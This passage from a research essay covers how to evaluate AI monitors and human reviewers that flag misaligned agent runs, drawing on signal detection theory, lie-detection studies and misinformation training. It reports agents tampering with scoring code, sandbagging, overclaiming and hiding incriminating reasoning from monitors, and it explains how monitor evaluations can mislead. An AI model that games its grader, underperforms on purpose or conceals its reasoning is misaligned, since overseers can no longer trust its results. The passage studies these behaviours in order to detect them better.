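The same training looks useful, useless or harmful depending on the row. For safety purposes the first row is usually the right one, because an agent that tried to cheat and failed may succeed next time. Failed attempts can also be numerous. In *hacktrace*, for example, an audit of runs that the first round of labeling had skipped added 8,413 cases of cheating. Readers can look for signs that a study left out failed attempts, such as a definition of misalignment that requires the cheat to have worked, or a gap between the number of runs the researchers generated and the number they tested.

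A related problem arises when people check some verdicts more often than others. Suppose a developer reads every run that the untrained invented monitor flags but only one in ten of the rest, then calculates the rates from those runs. It finds 60 hits, 4 misses, 10 false alarms and 9 correct passes. The hit rate appears to be 94% and the false-alarm rate 53%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical research, describes the same pattern in studies that leave out patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed.

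In this example d′ is barely affected, at 1.47, but c falls from 0.51 to −0.80. A developer who changed its checking policy between the two tests could therefore wrongly conclude that training had greatly lowered the monitor's threshold for flagging. Counting each checked, unflagged run as ten runs corrects this.

### Misbehavior to order

Natural misbehavior can be hard to collect, so researchers sometimes prompt a model to misbehave, as METR did to get the sandbagging runs in MALT. Prompted runs may be more blatant than natural ones, and a monitor can learn to detect signs that the model was told to misbehave.

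The invented monitor's apparent improvement, from 60% to 80% hits with false alarms steady at 10%, could come about this way:

| Misaligned runs | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 prompted | 52 | 72 | 1.67, then 2.56 |
| 20 natural | 8 | 8 | 1.03, then 1.03 |
| All 100 | 60 | 80 | 1.53, then 2.12 |

The monitor has learned nothing about natural misbehavior. Splitting the hit rate by source shows this, although a modest gain could go unnoticed with only 20 natural runs.

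Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately, they tend to get "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a review of 184 studies in which this design tended to overstate a test's performance threefold.

Some natural misbehavior can be labeled without much judgment. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that are neither pressured nor told to lie, and compares what they report about their work with mechanical evidence of what they executed. This comparison shows whether a claim is false, but not whether the agent knew it was.

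### The mix of honest and misaligned runs

The base rate in a test doesn't have to match the base rate in real use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* points out that changing the base rate alone doesn't change the scores within each kind of run, so researchers can calculate precision for any base rate from the hit and false-alarm rates.

The base rate in the training material causes more trouble, because a monitor can learn it. Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 1.53 learns only how common misaligned runs were in training, and then sets its threshold to get as many verdicts right as possible at that rate. On a test where half the runs are misaligned, it would perform like this:

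| Misaligned share in training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of test runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 75% | 87% |

Every row has the same d′. People would probably shift less than this. The sign of such a shift is that the share of flagged runs drifts toward the share of misaligned runs in training while d′ stays the same.

The mix of runs in a test can affect discrimination itself if the monitor sees several runs at once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to the researchers' specifications and software engineers reviewed. In 268 runs the agent hacks its reward. The other 249 are benign, but to make the comparison hard, the researchers had the model write each one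 to resemble a particular hack without containing it.

Six models judged the runs either one at a time or in groups of five or ten, with 25%, 50% or 90% of each group benign. GPT-5.2 did best, and its detection rate rose from 45% on single runs to 63% in groups. All the models also got better at naming the type of hack as the benign share rose from 25% to 90%. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that ordinary runs give the models something to compare the hacks with. This explanation is plausible, and the effect resembles the advantage of seeing an honest and a misaligned run side by side.

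However, their "detection rate" is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and benign runs, and a looser threshold can raise it. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of about 1.3 and sees equal numbers of hacked and benign runs. If it flags 15% of the hacked runs and 1% of the benign ones, its macro F1 is 0.48. If only its threshold loosens, so that it flags 50% of the hacked runs and 10% of the benign ones, its macro F1 rises to 0.69, a bigger rise than GPT-5.2's. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this explanation particularly well. On single runs, it never flagged a benign run but missed many hacks, and in groups of ten it gained 34 points, more than any other model.

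Both explanations may be partly right, and hit and false-alarm rates for each mix would help distinguish them. In the meantime, a training study should use the same group size and mix in both tests.

### Recognizing the task instead of the cheating

Agents cheat more on some tasks than on others, so a monitor can seem able to detect cheating when it only recognizes the task. For example, an agent might cheat in 80 of 100 runs on a coding task with a badly protected grader, and in 20 of 100 runs on a coding task that is hard to cheat on. A monitor could give every run of the first task a suspicion score of 9 and every run of the second a score of 2, without reading any of them.

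There are 100 cheating runs and 100 honest ones in total, and so 10,000 pairs:

| Cheating run from | Honest run from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | Second task | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | Correct |
| First task | First task | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Second task | Second task | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | Tie |
| Second task | First task | 20 × 20 = 400 | Wrong |

With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.80. If the monitor flags every score above 5, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, which gives a d′ of 1.68. This is higher than the invented monitor's 1.53, even though this monitor cannot distinguish a cheating run from an honest run of the same task.

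This 0.80 is the pooled AUC, which compares runs across all tasks. The within-task AUC uses only pairs from the same task, and here it is exactly 0.5 because all those pairs are ties. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the relation between them:

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC

The weight w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the example, w is 32% and the between-task AUC is 6,400/6,800, or 0.94. With 100 tasks of these two kinds in equal numbers, w would be only 0.64%, so the pooled AUC would provide almost no evidence of whether the monitor can judge a particular run. If each task has only one run, w is zero and the within-task AUC can't be measured.

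The gap between pooled and within-task AUC can be large when predicting whether an agent will fail its task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 80,000 runs by three coding models. A predictor given only how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUC of 0.945 and a within-task AUC of 0.5. A predictor given the first five turns of each run had a pooled AUC of 0.69 and a within-task AUC of 0.54. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. After four words or word fragments, its AUC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. Neither study concerned cheating, which may leave clearer traces in a run than a coming failure.

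Training could easily raise reviewers' pooled AUC without changing their within-task AUC, for example by teaching them that agents cheat mostly on impossible tasks. A monitor can also memorize tasks that appear in both its training and test runs. Advani's best classifier had an AUC of 0.94 when the runs were split at random and 0.83 when no task appeared in both training and test. When Advani trained classifiers on airline customers and tested them on retail customers, or the reverse, the AUC was below 0.70.

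To measure within-task AUC, researchers need repeated runs of the same task by the same agent, some misaligned and some honest. They also have to decide how to combine tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gives equal weight to every pair of one misaligned and one honest run from the same task, so a task with 50 runs of each kind counts a hundred times as much as one with five of each. Averaging one AUC per task treats the tasks equally, but a small task's AUC depends on only a few runs.

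Another useful check is to give the monitor only the task description. If it does about as well as it does with the whole run, it isn't using much information from the agent's behavior.

Pooled AUC is still useful. Knowing which tasks agents are more likely to cheat on helps a developer decide where to assign reviewers, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues likewise found task difficulty useful for deciding where to allocate computing power. But this knowledge is weak evidence that an agent cheated in a particular run, so a training study should report both figures.

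### Labels from a model like the monitor

Human labeling is slow, so researchers often use an AI model to label runs as misaligned or not. If that model resembles the monitor, the two may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a test has 100 misaligned runs and 100 honest ones, and the labeling model mislabels 20 subtle cheats as honest. Before training, the monitor flags 60 of the misaligned runs, including 12 of those 20. Researchers then fine-tune it on the labeling model's labels. Afterward it flags none of the 20, but it flags 12 other misaligned runs that it had missed before. Both before and after training, it also flags 10 of the 100 honest runs.

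| Labels | Before training | After training | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 of 100 and 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 and 10 of 100 | 1.53, then 1.53 |
| From the labeling model | 48 of 80 and 22 of 120 | 60 of 80 and 10 of 120 | 1.16, then 2.06 |

Training has changed only which cheats the monitor misses, but d′ appears to rise by 0.90. Before training, the labeling errors made the monitor look worse than it was, because some of its correct flags counted as false alarms, but after training they make it look better than it is.

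*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a medical example with hypothetical numbers. A new test judged against an imperfect reference test appears to catch 80% of cases if the two tests err independently, and 96% if their errors on infected patients have a correlation of 0.4.

Language models often make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges, because the judges marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same mistake. The effect was especially large when the judge and the model came from the same provider.

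A labeling model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same factual claims. If the two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

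With one method of reading the models' judgments from their activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. If a labeling model and a monitor each miss 20% of misaligned runs, they would both miss 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The measured difference was similarly small, with 9.8% of false claims accepted by both models in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed-family pairs. With another method, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

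A labeling model with lower error rates would help more than one from a different family. People should also label a random sample of the test runs by hand. The sample has to include runs where the labeling model and the monitor agree, because any errors they share will be in those runs. If d′ is much lower when measured against the human labels than against the model's labels, the two models probably share mistakes.

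Labels can also leak into the text the monitor reads. Advani identified false successes partly by searching the agent's closing message for phrases such as "has been" and "successfully", so a classifier might have scored well by finding the same phrases. Removing the 30 most informative features lowered its AUC by only 0.001, and a classifier not given the closing message still reached an AUC of 0.92. The AppWorld labels came from a database field instead. These checks make leakage an unlikely explanation for most of the classifiers' success.

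### Labels for deception

A label can be accurate and independent of the monitor but still measure the wrong thing. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* gives an example from dentistry. Experts reading an X-ray can confirm a dark area at the root of a tooth, but agreeing with them doesn't show that an AI detects the disease.

This problem is especially severe for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a run as strategically deceptive, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, and Smith and colleagues describe three ways to get this wrong.

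The behavior may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, with no thought of what its owner will believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably just responding to the name.

A model that lies in a test may be playing a part, and an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is given the role of a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also wrote stage directions for itself, such as "I snap to attention", which suggests it was writing a character.

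The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

They consider five ways around these problems, and find each of them useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| Label statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and reflexes and roleplay cause the same confusion. |
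| Use the model's written reasoning as evidence of intent | Deception that the model never writes down gets labeled honest, so a monitor that only spots written confessions would look perfect. |
| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a known belief | Fine-tuning may only create a reflex, and checking that the belief took hold is as hard as checking any other belief. |
| Study deception that arises naturally | Actions are better evidence than words, but natural cases have many possible explanations. |
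| Train on simple deception and hope that it generalizes | It may, but nobody can confirm this without reliable examples of strategic deception. |

Smith and colleagues consider written reasoning a sound source of labels for 2025 models but expect it to become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which suggests that this decline has already begun.

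A more basic objection is that a single run may not show the agent's intent. For example, sandbagging can look identical to inability, and then no amount of training would let a monitor tell them apart. The problem gets worse if researchers search for runs that fool the monitor, because the easiest way to fool it is to remove the agent's incriminating reasoning. Without that reasoning, a security hole in the agent's code may look like an ordinary bug, and people can no longer tell whether the monitor was wrong to pass it.

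Some cases are clear enough to use despite this critique. Agents in METR's tests have tampered with the code that scores them instead of improving their solutions, and can acknowledge afterwards that this broke the rules. Labels for this kind of reward hacking depend mostly on what the agent did. The critique matters much more for deception and sandbagging. A study of these behaviors that uses only clear cases measures discrimination only on those cases.

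Rerunning the agent with something changed also helps. If it gets the dangerous questions right once it no longer has a reason to fail, sandbagging becomes a better explanation for the earlier failures than inability. Smith and colleagues recommend such comparisons to work out whether a behavior is strategic. The comparisons also provide evidence about the agent that the monitor is never shown, which makes the labels more independent of the monitor.

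Some runs will remain ambiguous. Advani put 361 of 1,730 failed runs in a separate category because their closing messages fitted both definitions or neither. Dropping such runs makes a test easier, and forcing them into one category adds errors to the labels. Researchers can calculate the change in d′ with the ambiguous runs left out, then with them counted as misaligned, and then with them counted as honest. If the gain appears only when they are left out, the training may have helped only with the easy cases.

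## Training people to spot lies, false news and AI misbehavior

Psychologists have trained people to catch liars for decades, and more recently to recognize false news. A developer would train human reviewers in much the same way, by showing them the signs of misbehavior and then testing whether they catch more of it. For several years, researchers credited false-news training with helping people catch more false stories, before others counted the extra false alarms, which are true stories flagged as false.

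### How well untrained people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments on 24,483 judges who had no training or lie-detection equipment. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 short messages from 16 strangers, half of them lies. On average, judges identified 47.6% of lies and 61.3% of truths.

If calling a message a lie counts as a flag, the hit rate is 47.6% and the false-alarm rate is 38.7%. The z-values are −0.06 and −0.29, so d′ is 0.23 and c is 0.17. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′ separately for 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. A d′ of 0.24 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, so someone who heard one lie and one truth would pick out the lie about 57% of the time. The positive c means people lean toward believing messages.

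The same paper also reports a "d" of about 0.40, which is easy to mistake for d′. This d is the difference between the average judgments of truths and lies, divided by the standard deviation across judges. Judges differ less from each other on a longer test because luck averages out, so d can rise even if they get no better at telling lies from truths. Suppose judges believe 61.3% of truths and 52.4% of lies, and differ from each other only by chance. Then d is 0.51 if each judges eight messages of each kind, and 1.02 if each judges 32 of each kind.

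Groups of judges differed mostly in how suspicious they were. Groups that caught more lies tended to recognize fewer truths (r = −0.53), as expected when groups differ much more in threshold than in discrimination.

Familiarity with the speaker may affect both discrimination and threshold. In experiments that tested this directly, judges with prior exposure to a speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges without it. Across the wider set of studies, judges also believed familiar speakers slightly more often. A reviewer who reads the same agent's runs every day might likewise become better at spotting its lies and also more inclined to trust it.

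### What lie-detection training changes

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained judges with a control group. On average, the trained judges were more accurate overall than the control group by 0.33 standard deviations (g). In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, the gain was 0.42 for lies and only 0.06 for truths.

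If training had only made judges more suspicious, their accuracy on truths should have fallen. The size of the drop depends on how much accuracy varies between judges. The estimates here assume that untrained judges perform like those in Bond and DePaulo's review, that each judges eight lies and eight truths, and that they differ only by chance. One standard deviation in accuracy is then about 17 or 18 percentage points, and a g of 0.42 raises accuracy on lies from 48% to 55%. The table shows the expected accuracy on truths under different explanations.

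| | Lies identified | Truths identified | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 48% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Training only moves the threshold | 55% | 54% | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Training only raises d′ and leaves c alone | 55% | 68% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Gains that Hauch and colleagues found | 55% | 62% | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The last row is about halfway between the two rows above it, which suggests that training both improved discrimination and made judges readier to call something a lie. But c also falls when only the curve for lies moves. Trained judges wrongly accuse about as many truth-tellers as before, so they may only have learned to notice more signs of deception in the lies. The averages fit both explanations, and d′ rises in both.

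The practical gain is small. If judges wrongly accused 10% of truth-tellers, the d′ values in the table imply that training would raise the share of lies they catch from 15% to 20%. This estimate is rough. Real judges differ by more than chance, so the same g would correspond to a larger gain in percentage points. The average over 11 studies could also combine studies where training improved discrimination with others where it only moved the threshold.

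Training in cues to truthfulness, instead of cues to deception, raised accuracy only on truths. This suggests that people get better at recognizing whatever they have studied, so a course that teaches reviewers only about cheating might not lower their false-alarm rate. Reviewers probably need to study honest runs too, including ones that failed.

Training on what people say had larger effects than training on body language or tone of voice. Feedback had only a small effect.

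### Weak evidence or poor judges

One explanation for the small gains is that lies leave little evidence. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the behaviors that accompany lying with the behaviors that lead people to think someone is lying. The two sets matched quite well, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses, whereas they would differ if judges relied on the wrong cues.

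People's explanations of how they judge are less accurate than their judgments. They say liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact was only weakly related to whom they judged to be lying (r = −0.15). An impression of incompetence was much more strongly related (r = 0.59). Hartwig and Bond conclude that judges rarely use the wrong cues and that the cues are weak. They argue that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve lie detection more than telling judges what to look for.

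In signal detection terms, the two curves overlap because of the material, so a better judge can do little to separate them. Some of Bond and DePaulo's results fit this view, since people's discrimination changed with the evidence, without any training. Judges who saw speakers on video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those who heard only the sound were right 53.0% of the time.

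Interviewers can also draw out more evidence, for instance by asking questions that make lying mentally harder. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can reach about 70% accuracy with such methods or with systematic ways of scoring a statement's content. If accuracy is the same on lies and truths, 70% implies a d′ of 1.05, more than twice the estimate for training above. The equivalent for AI agents would be to give reviewers more evidence by requiring fuller logs or rerunning an agent under changed conditions.

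Another study also found little benefit from knowing about cues. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 246 people whether liars use each of 17 features of speech more than truth-tellers do, less, or equally often. Participants answered correctly for 5.5 of the 17 on average. As a group, they recognized only coherence and inconsistency among the ten features that research has linked to lying or truth-telling. Each participant then judged four true and four false stories about bad experiences.

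Participants who knew more about the cues rated true stories as slightly more credible (r = 0.14), but their ratings of false stories were no different (r = 0.01). This looks like slightly better discrimination, because being more trusting would have raised both ratings. The relationship is very weak, though, and with yes/no verdicts it was not statistically significant for either kind of story. Nobody received any training, so the study can't show that teaching people the cues would have helped. At most, it gives a reason not to expect much from a list of warning signs.

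### Early claims for the Bad News game

People are much better at judging news than at judging liars, but they tend to be too skeptical of news and too trusting of liars. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a review covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries, found that people clearly rated true news as more accurate than false news, but were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. Training that only makes people more suspicious would therefore make them doubt true news even more.

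Bad News is a free browser game in which players build a fake-news empire and gain followers by using six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers compare it to a vaccine, because a weakened dose of misinformation is supposed to build resistance to real misinformation. More than a million people have played it. Go Viral! is a similar game.

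To test the game Bad News, researchers asked people to rate the reliability of headlines or tweets before and after playing. Players rated the fake ones lower afterwards, and the researchers concluded that the game had worked. Most of these tests contained few true items. In an experiment by Basol and colleagues, for example, players rated 18 false tweets and three true ones, and the researchers were mainly interested in the false ones.

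Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the data from five such studies using ROC curves. They found that neither game improved discrimination when the true and false items were comparable. Players became more likely to rate everything as false.

The table below shows some of the results, as listed by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*. The last two columns show how much players changed from before the game to after it, in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. These are ordinary effect sizes, not differences in d′.

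| Experiment | Participants | Change in discrimination | Change in skepticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) | About 14,200 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40* |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), second experiment | 110 | 0.20 | 0.87* |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
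| Iyengar and colleagues (2023) | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |

Skepticism rose more than discrimination in every experiment except the last. The evidence that discrimination did not change at all is weaker. The experiments by Basol and by Maertens were small and split their participants between the game and a control group, so they could easily have missed a modest gain. The 2022 experiment, which had 1,216 players and found almost no change in discrimination, is much better evidence.

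Discrimination improved in the 2019 experiment, but Seabrooke and colleagues argue that the choice of headlines produced this result. The 2019 researchers had made up the false headlines, so players could not be sure about them. The true ones had been widely reported, and players rated them near the top of the scale even before the game. A player who became more suspicious of everything would still believe stories they already knew to be true, so only their ratings of false headlines would fall, which would look like better discrimination. A test of human reviewers could have the same flaw if its honest runs were so plainly innocent that even a very suspicious reviewer would not flag them.

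Independent replications supported the reanalysis. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of undergraduates each repeat Basol's experiment with more true tweets. Among the 353 participants they analyzed, those who played Bad News lowered their ratings of false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and of true tweets by 0.51. Those who played Tetris showed no comparable drop.

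The players' AUC did not improve relative to the Tetris group's. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about eight times as likely if the groups' AUC did not differ after the game as if it did. This is more informative than a nonsignificant result. One of the four teams found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones (p = 0.04), but the effect disappeared when Graham and colleagues combined the data.

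General skepticism could do harm, because most of the news people see is true. The same applies to reviewers, since most runs are honest. If 50 of 1,000 runs are misaligned, and a course raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points, reviewers will catch five more misaligned runs and wrongly flag 95 more honest ones.

### Why the game might not have taught discrimination

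Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons, and each of them could apply to a course for reviewers.

The game focuses almost entirely on spotting misinformation and teaches little about recognizing true news. Similarly, in the meta-analysis of lie-detection training, teaching people cues to deception did little to improve their accuracy on truths.

Some of the techniques the game teaches also appear in reliable news. Reputable newspapers' coverage can be highly polarized, for example, so players who learn to distrust polarizing language will distrust some true stories. Similarly, reviewers could gain little from checking for edited test files if honest agents edit them nearly as often as cheating agents do. Before teaching a warning sign, a developer should count how often it occurs in honest runs.

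The third reason is that the game teaches explicit rules, while people seem to judge news partly by intuition. In one experiment that Seabrooke and colleagues describe, participants said they were guessing or using intuition for most headlines but still did better than chance. Practice on many examples might therefore work better than teaching rules.

Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, tested whether training helps people tell true headlines from false ones. They randomly assigned 282 people to four groups. One group practiced sorting true and false headlines with immediate feedback on each answer, another did the same exercise as a game, a third played the game Bad News, and the last did nothing. All of them then rated headlines they had not seen before. Discrimination did not differ significantly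 between the groups, and the Bayesian analysis gave very strong evidence of no difference.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues think they could correct several problems with the exercise. Headlines may also contain too little evidence for practice to help much. Similar practice has taught people to tell apart bird species and painters' styles, and Seabrooke and colleagues report that it markedly improved people's ability to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Such practice seems to work when the categories differ in ways the learner can see.

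### Feedback, and the study from India

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added feedback to the game Bad News instead of replacing the game. In one version, players who had finished the game rated a series of headlines and said which manipulation technique, if any, each one used. They then learned whether they were right.

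In two randomized experiments, with 191 and 321 participants, people who played the game and got feedback were better at identifying both false and true news a week later than people who only played. In four more experiments, run inside Bad News and another game, Harmony Square, the improvement came mainly from players recognizing more true news. General suspicion would have made them recognize less of it, and signal detection analyses confirmed that discrimination had improved.

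The effects inside the game were small, however. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,558 players, discrimination rose by 0.06 standard deviations with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it. Skepticism increased in both groups, by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without. These four experiments were not randomized either, because the researchers collected data with and without feedback at different times. Feedback probably limits the general suspicion the game creates, and it may improve discrimination a little.

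The last row of the table above comes from an experiment in India, where Iyengar and colleagues found the largest gain in discrimination of any of these experiments. This gain is harder to explain because every participant saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Each set also contained only two true headlines and six false ones, so a single true headline determined half of a participant's score on true news.

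Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian nationals, about half of whom saw the two sets in reverse order. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The 95% interval for the change is roughly ±0.16 standard deviations, which clearly rules out a gain of 0.45 in this group.

The follow-up doesn't quite support the order of the headlines as the explanation, even though that result might suggest it. The 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order showed no significant gain either, although they should have if the second set had been easier. The difference may have come from who took part or from the headlines being older by then. It could also be chance, which can have a large effect when each test has only eight headlines.

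A Swedish classroom study by Axelsson and colleagues is probably more favorable to the game than its critics allow. The average AUC of 516 students rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues call this negligible because the reported effect size was only 0.06. But a rise of 0.04 would equal 0.06 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.67, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The reported effect size must be wrong or mean something else. On the equal-width model, the rise corresponds to an increase in d′ from about 1.6 to 1.9, which would be worthwhile. However, the study had no control group and the students rated the same items twice, so the game may not have caused the rise.

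### Two large analyses that disagree

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of games and other kinds of inoculation. On average, inoculation lowered belief in false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in true information by 0.20, which a change of threshold cannot explain. But in the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also analyzed, the effect on belief in true news was mostly negative. The favorable average seems to depend on the other studies, some of which did not use games.

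Two later analyses went back to individual participants' answers and applied signal detection theory. They reached opposite conclusions.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more skeptical in general.

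*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more inclined to call information false but did not improve discrimination. Reminders to think about accuracy had no significant effect on discrimination or the threshold. Paying people for correct answers was the only intervention that improved discrimination without moving the threshold.

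Simchon and colleagues have far more data on inoculation than the preprint does. The preprint's total includes many other kinds of training, and its largest analysis had only 2,711 people who received inoculation alone and 1,466 who received it with feedback. Its finding that feedback alone has no effect is based on 57 people. It also had to turn rating scales into yes/no answers. On some scales this meant discarding midpoint answers and excluding the people who gave them, and 27.7% of participants dropped out of the data overall. Those people may well have been the least certain. Yes/no answers also make d′ depend on the threshold if the two curves have different widths.

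Simchon and colleagues' analysis is large, but Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it used only their own research group's experiments. If these share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't help. For example, if the false headlines all have obvious signs of manipulation that real misinformation often lacks, training could teach people to recognize those signs. Their discrimination on the test would then improve without their becoming any better at judging the news they actually see. Stafford also notes that an independent group, Hoes and colleagues, found more skepticism and no better discrimination in 2024. He still thinks Simchon and colleagues' analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works.

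The newer versions probably improve discrimination somewhat on headlines like those in the training group's own tests. It is still unclear whether people carry this improvement over to other news. The claim that the original game mainly increased suspicion has better support, from both the reanalysis and independent replications.

If paying people improves their discrimination, untrained reviewers aren't using all the skill they have. Researchers who pay only the trained group for accuracy, or just make that group feel its work matters more, could therefore mistake extra effort for learning.

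### People reviewing AI agents

None of the training experiments above used records of AI agents' work, so they provide no hit or false-alarm rates for people who review such records. METR's human reviewers can't supply these rates either, because their verdicts helped determine the labels that METR used to test its AI monitors. To measure how well people do, researchers would need records labeled independently of the reviewers' verdicts, such as from evidence the reviewers never see.

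Training would probably work better for reward hacking than the lie-detection results suggest. Reviewers of a run can check what the agent said against what it did, which people judging a stranger's story usually can't do. METR's best AI monitor had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking, compared with about 0.57 for people judging lies, so the runs must contain strong evidence that reviewers could learn to spot. Sandbagging may be closer to ordinary lying, since it can look identical to inability.

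People will often review runs that an AI monitor has already flagged, and they may make its verdicts worse. Loconte and colleagues gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, along with the verdicts of a supposed AI lie detector. Half of the accounts contained lies. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Each verdict came with a confidence level, and participants could then give their own judgment.

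People followed the more accurate detector more closely. But they deviated more from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it classified someone as lying. Their changes either worsened the detector's performance or had no effect. In an earlier study that Loconte and colleagues describe, people who could overrule an algorithm that was 69% accurate reduced its accuracy to chance.

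A short calculation shows why people had so little to contribute. When two sources of evidence are independent and someone combines them perfectly, their joint d′ is:

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

A detector that is right about 89% of both lies and truths has a d′ of 2.45. Combining it perfectly with the judgment of a person whose d′ is 0.23 would raise this only to 2.46, so any mistake in how people weigh the two sources is likely to reduce accuracy by more than the person adds.

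The same formula gives a more encouraging result for reviewers with real skill. If a monitor and a reviewer each have a d′ of 1.53 and notice different things, together they could reach 2.16. Training is therefore most useful if it teaches reviewers to find evidence that the monitor misses. A reviewer who learns to judge as the monitor does may do well when tested alone but add little to the system.

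Loconte and colleagues partly attribute the rejected accusations to people's overconfidence in their own ability. They also suggest that people assume honesty by default and worry about the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Reviewers may worry less about accusing software, in which case they would dismiss fewer correct alarms than these participants did, but the experiment did not test this.

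### Long sessions and rare cheating

In real work, reviewers read many runs, and nearly all are honest. Both conditions are likely to make reviewers' criterion stricter, so that they need more evidence before they flag a run, as happens to factory inspectors over a long shift.

A falling hit rate doesn't show whether discrimination or the threshold has changed. A reviewer might start the day with 60% hits and 10% false alarms, like the hypothetical untrained monitor, but catch only 40% of misaligned runs by the afternoon.

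| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Afternoon, if only the threshold has drifted | 40% | 4% | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Afternoon, if the reviewer now misses clues | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |

Reminding the reviewer how serious a missed cheat is might restore the morning's hit rate in the second row. In the third row, it would mostly add false alarms, and shorter sessions would help more.

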